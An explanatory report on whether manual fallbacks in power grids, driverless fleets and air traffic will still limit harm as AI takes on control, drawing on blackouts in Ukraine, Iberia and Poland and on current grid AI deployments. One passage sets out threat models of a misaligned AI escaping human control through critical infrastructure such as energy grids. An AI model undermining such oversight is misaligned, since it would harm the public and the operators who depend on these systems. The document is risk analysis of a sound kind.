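# AI and automation in power grids, vehicle fleets and air traffic: will today's limits on damage hold into the 2030s?

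## What limits the damage today, and why the limits might fail

Computers help run power grids, driverless vehicle fleets and air traffic control, and all three can break down or be attacked. The harm has been limited so far, partly because people with fairly simple equipment can take over when automated control fails, or at least bring things to a safe stop. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now doing more of the work, and it is uncertain whether those people and that equipment will still be available and useful in the 2030s.

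### How the three systems run

A power grid has to produce electricity at the rate its customers use it, second by second. The large generators on one network run at a common frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. The United States has three such networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, each synchronised at 60 hertz, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017). Robert Knake's memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* (2017), puts the whole American system at 3,300 utilities, 55,000 substations and 200,000 miles of high-voltage line.

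Control room staff watch measurements from the substations and open or close switches remotely through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Much of their job is dispatch, which means deciding from minute to minute which power plants, batteries and other resources run, and at what output. Software works out the cheapest mix that the lines can carry, and operators step in when something looks wrong. Automatic devices, known as protection, work independently of the control room and disconnect equipment or customers when electrical conditions become dangerous. A protective relay can act on its local measurements in a fraction of a second.

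Software on board a driverless taxi processes readings from cameras and other sensors, plans a path and steers. When it cannot resolve a situation, such as a fallen tree half blocking a lane, it sends a question to remote assistance staff, who answer but do not normally drive the vehicle. If no useful answer comes, the vehicle pulls over or stops where it is, and a recovery crew may have to drive or tow it away. One stopped car is only a nuisance, but many at once cause traffic problems, as happened in San Francisco when robotaxis stalled during a power cut in December 2025.

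Air traffic control involves two jobs, separation and flow management. Controllers handle separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Each team follows the traffic in a block of airspace on a display and gives pilots headings and heights by radio. Flow managers adjust schedules and routes so that no airport or stretch of airspace receives more traffic than it can handle. They often work hours ahead, and one of their main tools is keeping aircraft on the ground. If a control centre goes down, the aircraft already flying still have pilots aboard, and airliners carry collision-warning equipment that works without ground systems.

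A car can stop, and an aircraft that has not yet departed can stay on the ground, but a power grid has no similarly harmless fallback, because shutting it down causes a blackout.

### Harm as a product of three numbers

A damage limit is the most harm that a failure or attack can do before protection, fallback or repair stops it. For rough work one can write

harm ≈ people affected × harm per person per hour × hours

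with harm in whatever unit suits the case (dollars, injuries, hours of delay), so long as nobody mixes them.

In an invented city of one million people, the grid operator loses its control software. Each hour that one person spends without power counts as one unit of harm. If nobody can restore any power until engineers have rebuilt the software, which takes 48 hours, the harm is 1,000,000 × 1 × 48, or 48 million units. With a fallback, crews at the substations contain the failure to 200,000 people by cutting off the districts in trouble and holding the rest steady. The crews then use telephones and hand switching to supply those districts in turns, three hours out of four. This slower but safe operation reduces the average harm to a quarter of a unit per person per hour. The crews also know how to bring the network back without the software, so normal service returns after six hours instead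 of 48. The harm is now 200,000 × 0.25 × 6, or 300,000 units, which is 160 times less.

Because the three factors multiply, the harm becomes eight times as large if the fallback decays until each factor has doubled. Someone watching only one of them might not be very alarmed.

In air traffic, the factor that matters most is the harm per person per hour. A controller who thins out the traffic avoids a possible collision by delaying flights, and a delay does very little harm per person per hour, even when it affects a great many people.

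The formula is crude because harm per hour is not constant. Hospital generators run out of fuel and food spoils, so the hundredth hour of a blackout is worse than the first. A more exact calculation would multiply the number of people affected by the harm rate for each hour, then add up the results. Published estimates suggest that this matters a good deal. Knake describes the Northeast blackout of 2003 as fifty million people without power for four days, at a cost of $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly 80 cents to $2 per person per hour. He also cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million people without power and costs $243 billion. The cost is 24 to 61 times higher with not quite twice as many people affected, so duration and harm per person per hour would together have to be some 13 to 33 times larger. The two estimates probably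 count costs differently, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, most of the difference between a bad blackout and a terrible one seems to come from how long it lasts and how much harm each hour does.

A damage limit also leaves out how often failures happen. The National Academies discuss ways to reduce the likelihood, magnitude and duration of large blackouts, but the formula includes only magnitude and duration. AI could make failures on a grid less frequent while also making the worst failure more severe.

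### What counts as a manual fallback

Manual fallback means the people, equipment and procedures that keep a system running, or stop it safely, without its automated control. Several other safeguards resemble it but serve a different purpose.

Protection systems keep equipment from burning out and can stop a fault from spreading, mostly by disconnecting parts of the grid. If a whole region loses power, someone still has to work out how to restore it.

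Backup equipment duplicates the automated control. The National Academies noted in a later report that all the regional transmission organisations, which run the grid across much of the United States, keep backup control centres. A second centre protects well against a fire in the first, but not against a fault in software that both centres run.

Human approval is another limit. In an advisory system, software recommends an action, which a person must approve before it takes effect. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning in this role. It gives operators "real-time insights and recommendations" and they make the decisions. Under direct control, software carries out its own decisions without a person approving each one.

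A person who approves an AI's plans is not necessarily a fallback, because checking a plan is less demanding than making one, and the checking can itself go badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two problems. A person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue the service afterwards. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical case of bad approval. A grid company's AI assistant, working from corrupted information, recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it.

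A better test of a manual fallback is to switch off the automation and see whether the service continues or at least stops safely.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting worse runs like this.

1. Fallbacks limit the harm today.
2. By the 2030s AI will hold control that people hold now, or will run systems at speeds and volumes that people cannot take over.
3. The fallbacks will shrink, and nobody will deliberately keep them.
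4. Attackers, or a misaligned AI, will be able to use the new control.

If all four are true, the limits that people measure today understate the harm possible in the 2030s.

Ukraine is the standard evidence for premise 1. Knake cites a report by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, which credits a return to manual control with largely mitigating the 2015 attack on the grid there. But he also wrote in 2017 that most experts believed a switch to manual operation would be difficult in the United States, and newer systems might not allow manual controls at all. In Automation World's *The Cybersecurity Threat for Critical Infrastructures*, a trade-press article, researchers at the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a think tank, credit "redundancy systems and physical failsafes" with protecting the grid from catastrophe, while a colleague points to reports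 that the American grid, unlike Ukraine's, typically has no manual backup. If the colleague is right, something other than manual fallback already limits much of the damage in the United States, perhaps protection or the variety of separately run utilities. Premise 1 would then be only partly true there, and the loss of manual skills would matter less than the argument implies.

Premise 2 holds if AI moves from advice to direct control, or if people keep the formal right to decide but the system becomes too fast or too busy for them, as when controllers have to handle by voice a volume of traffic that only software could manage. Current government advice mostly discourages direct control. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance with several partner agencies on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical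 equipment. They place predictive machine-learning models mostly in the operating layers and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly in the business offices. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, and that owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also warn that where AI acts directly on the controls, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them", which is a reason to take the premise seriously.

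The dispute over premise 3 is about money and habit. The same agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose, through lack of practice, the manual skills they need when it fails (skill decay). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, adds that companies may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the strongest version of the argument, in which a series of small decisions that look sensible, each saving time or money, ends with essential infrastructure that "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse".

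Some people, however, are deliberately keeping fallbacks. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reported in May that CISA had launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for isolation and recovery. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to practise "the transition to manual". In July CISA (2026) and its partners published guidance on physically separating vital systems and regularly testing the plans. Researchers have written similar conditions into their designs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) allows full AI control but requires that the system can drop to lower levels of automation when a fault occurs. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) allows more autonomy only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take back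 control in time.

So premise 3 is false if it means that nobody is trying, but it may still be true in the sense that matters. Isolation mostly means cutting the control system off from outside networks while the automation inside keeps running. Operators switch to manual operation only if isolation fails. CI Fortify is advice, so each operator decides whether to pay for the staff and drills.

Premise 4 introduces the attack surface, which is every point through which someone could interfere with a system. E&E News quoted Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents large investor-owned utilities, as saying that automation gives operators a better view of the grid, "but it also increases the attack surfaces". The National Academies took much the same view in 2017, in a passage that MeriTalk reproduced, and said the better view also improves resilience during outages.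 *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, published by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC in July 2026, lists advanced AI among the developments making malicious actors more capable.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could escape human control only if it had the capability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Their examples of critical deployments include energy grids. They report that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch harmful behaviour. In February 2026, they judged that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control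 risks", but this judgement covers only the models of early 2026 and doesn't rule out such risks in the 2030s.

The argument also does not strictly need premise 4. If premises 1 to 3 hold, an ordinary software fault could do more harm than it does now, even without an attacker. Premise 4 adds intent, which means somebody might choose the worst moment to cause a fault.

The premises are also not independent. Part of the saving from handing control to AI comes from no longer paying people who could do the work by hand, so premise 3 is more likely if premise 2 is true. If each premise had, for illustration, a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, if they were independent, and it is higher because premises 2 and 3 are linked.

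Besides the four stated premises, the whole discussion assumes that a fallback fails independently of what it backs up. When one event disables several components that were expected to fail separately, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes this problem at ports, where a network failure, a cyberattack or a storm can leave remote operators unable to intervene just when the automated system needs them. Remote assistance for driverless cars also depends on a working data link. Thapa and colleagues see a newer form of the problem in AI itself, since organisations that look independent may depend on the same models, data and cloud providers.

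A fallback gives much less protection when the events that disable the automated control often disable the fallback too. Suppose a system loses its automated control once in ten years and its fallback fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both happen together about once in a thousand years. If half of the events that disable the control also disable the fallback, both fail about once in twenty years.

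## Containing a blackout and restoring power by hand

Premise 1 in the case for expecting worse is that fallbacks limit the harm today. This is only partly true of power grids, where operating by hand can shorten a blackout a great deal but does little to limit its size. A disturbance usually has to be stopped from spreading within seconds, and automatic equipment does nearly all of this. Restoring power takes hours at best, and people do most of that work.

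### Stopping the spread

When a large power plant fails, the spinning generators that remain make up the difference for a moment out of their own momentum. They slow down as they do so, and the frequency drops. At first it falls at roughly

rate of fall ≈ (normal frequency ÷ 2H) × shortfall as a share of the network's rated output

where H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that rated output. Take an invented network running at 50 hertz, the European standard, with H equal to 5 seconds. If it suddenly loses a tenth of its output, the frequency falls by (50 ÷ 10) × 0.1, or half a hertz per second. Unless something responds, it reaches 49 hertz in two seconds, and at that level European grids begin to cut off customers automatically. No control room can act that fast.

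Generators and batteries running below full output respond first, automatically raising their output as the frequency falls. Operators then bring in slower plants to take over from them. If these reserves cannot cover the gap, relays disconnect customers in blocks until demand matches the remaining supply. Lines to a neighbouring region can also open, splitting the network so that a disturbance on one side does not spread to the other.

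People can do slower versions of the same things when a disturbance develops slowly enough. *The Many Causes of Grid Failure*, a chapter of a 2017 National Academies study, lists redispatching power plants, rotating blackouts and deliberately splitting off part of the network. The Northeast blackout of 2003 grew over hours from a single line touching a tree, but software faults had left the operators unaware of it. In 2011 a problem at one substation in Arizona became a major outage across Southern California within minutes.

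Protective equipment can make a blackout bigger, because each disconnection shifts load onto whatever is still running. But virtually all key components disconnect before damage can occur, according to the National Academies, so a cascading blackout seldom does serious physical harm beyond the initial failure. Crews can then restart equipment that still works, which is largely why most blackouts end in hours.

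Nobody can safely test these defences against an attacker on a live grid, so researchers use simulations. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated an attacker who takes over large numbers of internet-connected air conditioners and heaters to change household demand abruptly. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1 per cent rise in demand set off a cascade of failures that took out 263 lines and cut off 86 per cent of the load.

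Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which modelled a large North American network of more than 5,000 nodes and represented more realistically how protection reacts as a cascade develops. The attacks could still split the network, and automatic load shedding cut off some customers, but a wide variety of attacks caused no general blackout. The two teams used different grids, so protection may not explain the whole difference between their results. Even so, the 2019 result is probably the better guide to this kind of attack, because a model with too little protection lets an imbalance grow when a real grid would stop it early.

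Simulated protection handles only the kinds of trouble included in the model, however, and Spain and Portugal had a different kind on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls the collapse Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first of its type. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) starts the sequence with three losses of generation in Spain within 20 seconds, totalling 2,010 megawatts. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the load then lost at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, so the first losses were equal to about 6 per cent of the load eventually lost.

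The problem was excessive voltage. Generators disconnected when the voltage climbed too high, and because they had been helping to hold it down, it climbed further. Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Shedding is meant to correct a shortage of power, and it tends to raise the voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

Hand operation was part of the problem here. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that lower it, which operators connect and disconnect manually. They had disconnected some earlier that day, when swings in the system had lowered the voltage. By 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use, and ENTSO-E's panel found that operators had no time to connect the rest. Faster automatic control of voltage might have prevented the blackout, which makes this a difficult case for anyone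 who wants to keep people in charge of grids.

Spain's lines to France and Morocco opened automatically within seconds. According to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, this separation kept the rest of Europe supplied. Only a small area of south-western France lost power, very briefly.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so operators cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. The National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption*, another chapter of the 2017 study, describes the usual sequence. If a neighbouring area still has power, operators restore power inwards from the border with it. If none does, they begin with black-start plants, which can start without outside power and are often hydroelectric.

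The black-start plants first send power to other power stations along lines chosen in advance. Early priorities include nuclear plants, which need outside power to shut down safely, and the pumping stations that keep gas flowing to gas-fired generators. Operators then add customers in blocks, with hospitals and other critical users among the first, and match each block with enough generation to hold the frequency steady. They may build several small islands of supply and run them separately before synchronising and joining them. Some customers have to wait even after their local lines are live, because there is not yet enough generation for everyone.

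If the monitoring system still works, operators can see which lines are live and do much of the switching from the control room. Otherwise, crews have to visit substations to check switch positions, measure voltages and confirm whether lines are live. That takes enough people who know the equipment, and a way for them to talk to the control room when the telephones may also be failing.

Spain and Portugal restored power after a blackout in 2025 with their neighbour's grid intact. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, eight islands were running in Spain, according to the trade outlet Power Peak Digest, and operators had partly reconnected the country to the rest of Europe. Portugal's transmission network was back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Infobae's *Expertos europeos ratifican que el gran apagón fue causado por múltiples factores* (2026), citing the panel's findings, gives the restoration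 times as 12 and 16 hours. Customers waited a little longer, with 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand supplied by 07:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the country's transmission grid. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the last restorations at around 17 hours.

If all of the nearly 60 million people affected had been without power for 16 hours, the total would be about 960 million person-hours. The true total must be well below that, because many people had power back by the evening. If supply had returned at an even pace, the total would be about half that figure.

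Spain's recovery may have depended partly on luck. Some of the first black-start attempts failed, and certain lines tripped repeatedly. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reported that the regulator, the CNMC, had inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. The CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective". It also found that some power stations in the contingency plans were unavailable when the operators needed them, so they had to use others, and that nobody had ever comprehensively tested the process. Spain had enough spare options to absorb those failures, along with working control systems, a neighbouring grid that still had power, and no attacker interfering with the restart.

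### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened switches at about 30 substations of three regional utilities in Ukraine, cutting off some 225,000 customers. Kessler writes in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that they also disabled remote control of many of the substations, erased data on the utilities' computers and cut the backup power at two control centres. Operators could no longer restore supply remotely.

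Crews could restore power by hand because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. E&E News reports that they did so within six hours and puts the number of customers affected at nearly 250,000. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

Six hours without power for 225,000 customers comes to 1.35 million customer-hours. If the substations had lacked manual controls and the utilities had needed two weeks (336 hours) to rebuild their control systems before restoring power, the total would have been 75.6 million customer-hours, 56 times as much.

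Both figures in that comparison are uncertain. Kessler writes that most customers had power again in under six hours and that the outage lasted less than ten, so it totaled at most 2.25 million customer-hours. Using that maximum lowers the ratio to about 34. The two weeks is an assumption. The attackers had opened switches without wrecking the heavy equipment, and electricians could perhaps have worked around the disabled controls much sooner. If that had taken three days, the ratio to the six-hour figure would be 12. Hand operation made a large difference under all of these estimates, and Ukraine remains the clearest support for premise 1.

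But nobody had planned this. The utilities still had manual controls because they had not replaced them, and a modernisation programme could have removed the controls without anyone seeing that as the loss of a defence.

### Whether automated utilities have less to fall back on

Several American specialists drew that lesson soon after the attack. Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, Tim Roxey of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, and Andy Bochman of the Idaho National Laboratory had already argued in *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure* for putting people and non-programmable controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. They wrote that each major piece of equipment now depends on hundreds of digital devices. One of them recalled a man who "used to sleep at the substation with his dog" and changed settings on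 request. On their view, a utility without someone like him, or some isolated equivalent, has neither the practice nor the equipment to do what the Ukrainians did.

E&E News collected several replies. Tom Fanning, who then ran the utility Southern Company, said the industry could operate manually and "used to do it". That is some comfort, though people who did it a generation ago may have retired. Marty Edwards, who led the government's emergency team for industrial control systems, thought the practicality of manual operation depended on geography, because a utility can staff its substations much more easily in one small region than across several states. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, called a return to manual operation at the expense of cyber defences "a step backward" and preferred better software and faster patching. Eric Spiegel of Siemens USA, which sells grid equipment,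 said a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts but conceded that it gives attackers more ways in.

Thomas's objection is strongest as a point about budgets. Better software lowers the chance that an attack succeeds and manual controls reduce the harm when one does, and a utility can pay for both unless money is very tight. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because crews in trucks can work through thirty substations in a compact area in a day, but a blackout across several American states could involve thousands.

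American utilities have a lot of practice restoring power, mostly after storms. They lend each other crews under mutual assistance agreements, sometimes over thousands of miles. The National Academies doubted that this would carry over to recovery from a cyberattack. Visiting line workers can put up poles, but visiting engineers may face an unfamiliar, poorly documented control system. The Academies also thought that most utilities had too few staff of their own with direct experience of large-scale recovery from a cyberattack.

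Kessler, who worked for the power company AES, expected rooftop solar, batteries and small local grids that can run on their own to help more than old switches would, by making a widespread blackout much harder to cause. The National Academies agreed in part, saying that small power sources close to customers make it easier to balance supply and demand during a restart, but only if operators can see and control them. These sources also make the sequence of restart steps more complicated.

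Ukraine cannot settle the argument alone, because it is an example only of the less automated kind of system. Poland is closer to the more automated kind.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

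The wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local networks, which could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating because their equipment did not need the broken link from moment to moment. This did not depend on staff taking over, since the substations that connect such farms to the grid typically have nobody on site. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation as well, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

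The large heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its security software detected and blocked the attackers' data-destroying program.

The attack did disrupt a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine and process-water treatment system stopped at about seven in the morning. Maintenance was under way, and the company at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. Staff began the recovery at about half past seven, while the attackers were still active in the plant's network, and the attackers stayed there until about ten past ten. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators' quick response with keeping the outage short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

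People limited the damage at this plant by resetting the affected controllers and reloading saved copies of the control programs. This was not quite manual fallback, because they repaired the automation. For a plant with complicated machinery, this may be a more realistic defence than running everything by hand. It would have failed here if the attackers had also destroyed the backups, or if nobody on the morning shift had known how to install them.

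Luck also helped. The attackers cut communications at the farms when they might have cut generation, and 30 farms were too few to matter to the national grid. The same attack on several hundred farms could matter on a windy day with low demand. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection and control devices, which weakens the idea that protection will always work independently of everything else. And if the security software had missed the attack on the larger plant, nearly half a million customers might have depended on its staff responding as well as the staff at the smaller plant did.

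So the Polish case supports premise 1 less directly than the Ukrainian one does. The harm in Poland stayed small for several reasons, and it is not clear that hand operation in the strict sense was one of them.

### When there is nothing left to switch on

In every recovery so far, the equipment was largely intact, but the worst-case studies assume that much of it is damaged. The best known is *Business Blackout*, which Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. Knake's figures of 93 million people and $243 billion come from this report. In its scenario, an attack physically damages 50 generators that supply the north-eastern United States. Some areas get power back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks. In the most extreme version, the cost exceeds $1 trillion.

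That estimate depends almost entirely on the generators being broken. A cyberattack can in principle destroy a machine. Kessler mentions a 2007 test in which the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with a simulated one. Destroying 50 generators in service at once, each with its own protection and staff, would be much harder than destroying one in a test. Lloyd's presented the scenario as improbable but technologically possible, and the $243 billion is better read as an estimate of what such a failure would cost than as a forecast.

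Hand operation would help much less in such a case. Crews could give each district a few hours of the remaining electricity in turn, but they could not replace the missing supply. The National Academies thought that large-scale physical destruction could disrupt a grid for weeks or months. Spare equipment shortens a blackout of that kind. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them working in a substation in less than a week, which is quick for machines of that size.

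### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Utilities cannot easily rehearse any of this. The National Academies described black-start plans as "difficult or impossible to practice", because a full rehearsal would mean shutting down the grid. Untested plans tend to contain wrong assumptions, as with the unavailable power stations in Spain. According to E&E News, a joint review by NERC and the federal energy regulator found that all nine participating utilities had detailed recovery plans. The reviewers still wrote 102 pages on ways to strengthen them, including more emergency start-up and battery capacity.

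Grid operators can rehearse parts of a restart. In November 2018 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had utility crews practise restarting a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, under simulated cyberattack. Individual power stations can also test their black-start capability, meaning their ability to start without outside supply, and the recommendations of ENTSO-E's panel cover both this capability and its testing. González reports that the CNMC wants Red Eléctrica to monitor the essential stations more closely and to prevent their scheduled outages from coinciding. These measures address failures that have already happened, and they are cheap compared with rebuilding substations.

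The US Congress took up hand operation soon after the attack on Ukraine, long before CI Fortify. E&E News reported that the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act would provide $11.5 million for national laboratories to test how well "analog and nondigital" controls withstand remote attack, with a report after two years. Congress passed a version in December 2019 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The law set up a pilot programme for utilities that volunteered and a working group to prepare an engineering strategy.

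The Department of Energy published that strategy, the *National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy*, in June 2022. It encourages engineers to design energy systems so that the loss or misuse of digital controls cannot lead to the worst physical consequences. A manual or analogue backup is one way to do this. Neither the law nor the strategy requires utilities to keep hand-operated switches or staff who know how to use them.

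## How much control AI has in grid dispatch

Premise 2 is that AI will take over control from people or outpace them. This had not happened in the control rooms of large Western grids by autumn 2026, judging by what grid operators and their suppliers have published. AI there forecasts, sorts and recommends, and a person approves. The premise has more support outside the control room, where companies already steer large numbers of home batteries, solar inverters and car chargers with software that does not wait for approval.

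### A scale of authority

Software can have more or less authority over a grid, and it helps to separate five levels.

1. Forecasting: software predicts demand, wind and solar output or equipment failures.
2. Alarm sorting: software picks out the warnings that deserve attention and may suggest a cause.
3. Recommendation: software proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person approves it.
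4. Action unless vetoed: software announces an action and carries it out after a set time unless someone stops it.
5. Direct control: software acts without waiting for anyone.

An advisory system only recommends actions. If the operator is on the telephone and doesn't respond, its recommendation lapses, whereas a system that acts unless vetoed goes ahead.

Software has directly controlled parts of power grids for decades. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of selected power plants every few seconds to hold the frequency and the flows between regions at their planned values. Market software works more slowly. In Texas, a program called security-constrained economic dispatch recalculates the cheapest safe output for each plant about every five minutes, and the results go out to the plants. Operators watch and can override these results, but they don't approve each one.

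Conventional programs already do the minute-to-minute dispatch, so AI cannot take much of it away from people. Human operators decide which lines and plants may be out of service, switch lines and voltage equipment, and order power cuts in an emergency. They also have to notice when the software's estimate of the grid's state is wrong. AI could take over some of this work or replace the conventional programs.

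Conventional programs can also go wrong, even though engineers wrote their equations. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong inputs to the dispatch program, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. These were market errors, and ERCOT does not suggest that they endangered supply. Still, they are a sign that people may pay little attention to a program once its results usually look right.

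Another difficulty is that a program trained on past data can become less accurate as conditions change. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, give the pandemic as an example. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia, and its weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020. A model trained on earlier years would have had no basis in its data for predicting that drop. When accuracy declines gradually, they write, it is hard to tell when staff should retrain the model or switch to a backup.

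This matters even for forecasting, at the bottom of the scale, because a forecast may go straight into a program that has direct control. Suppose a forecast overstates tomorrow evening's wind power by 2,000 megawatts. The scheduling software may then leave that much capacity switched off at slow-starting plants, and the operators may discover the gap too late to start them. The forecasting model would in effect have some control over power plants, although nobody gave it that authority. A tool's place on the scale therefore depends on whether its output is only shown on a screen or goes into another program.

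### What grid operators have deployed

The most ambitious American AI deployment with a detailed public description is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines need CAISO's permission to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. Its staff receive more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours in total, or a little under three and a half minutes per request.

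*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes AI agents that CAISO now uses daily for this review. One agent checks more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. Others answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and watch critical outages for new problems. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

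That means CAISO's system is limited to sorting alarms and making recommendations. Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, the company that built the system, and his figures are about speed. He reports neither an error rate nor how often reviewers overrule the agents, so it is unclear how much of the review people still do in practice.

PJM has been more cautious. Walter and colleagues describe a model that read outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be switched on. It worked reasonably well in a study, but PJM left the job to people because each company's tickets had to be prepared differently. Another method calculated which customers to disconnect when several lines had problems at once. A violent windstorm in 2022 had left PJM with 16 transmission outages, but its usual tools and procedures dealt with one problem at a time. The method passed its tests, but PJM's staff concluded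 that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it went to a transmission owner.

PJM also abandoned a successful forecast of power exchanges with neighbouring grids because it had no dedicated staff to maintain the model, which volunteers had built alongside their regular jobs. This is probably some evidence against the view that staff shortages will lead utilities to adopt AI quickly, since they would also need staff to maintain the AI.

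In Texas, ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts cover two hours, a day and a week ahead. Staff see them in a tool for analysing problems, so a person decides whether to act on them. In August 2025 ERCOT was still developing its tool for finding pricing anomalies. It listed language models that recommend power cuts during emergencies only as a possible future use, and said that adoption had been slow partly because experts could not see how the models produce their answers.

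The papers from PJM and ERCOT are a year or two old, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the papers' objections about accuracy may be out of date. Their objections about missing staff, scattered data and security rules depend less on how good the model is.

Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory, have gone further towards an assistant for live operations. They have built two tools that recommend actions but do not carry them out. eGridGPT combines a language model with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the grid on which the assistant can test an action before recommending it. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes an outage study that runs 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. The related tool, SEA-IT, reads alarms from substations, suggests what is wrong and asks the operator to approve a response.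 *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) showed the SEA-IT dashboard in June, running on the laboratory's own computers.

Kroposki's next step is a "fully automated" combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin. This seems to mean that software would choose and run the simulations, while people would still make decisions about the real grid. The diagram still includes an operator who coordinates with other sectors and reads the results.

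Other research groups keep the same boundary. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed agents that look for overloaded lines, propose a remedy and rerun a conventional analysis to check it. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, wants AI to help with switching and dispatch while people keep manual control. In late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in 26 countries. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* selects five uses for their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid could survive a disturbance, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving overloaded lines. Only the last is mainly about moving power.

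### China's plans for dispatch

China has set official targets for AI in energy, and their wording leaves more room for direct control. The National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025) calls for at least five specialised large models in deep use by 2027, and at least ten demonstration projects. The five models are for the whole energy industry, including coal and oil, so the grid's share might be only one or two. By 2030 China is supposed to be generally world-leading in energy AI, with breakthroughs in "intelligent power regulation". *Deep dive*, by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, interprets that term as AI-enabled grid dispatch.

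The two bodies ask companies to "explore" using AI both to support dispatch decisions and to control dispatch. Decision support is at the recommendation level of the scale, while control could be at any higher level. The bodies' list of typical applications mentions only "auxiliary decision-making for dispatching" in this area. For looking after equipment, however, they want agents that can sense, decide and execute on their own. They do not specify for any of these uses whether a person must approve each action.

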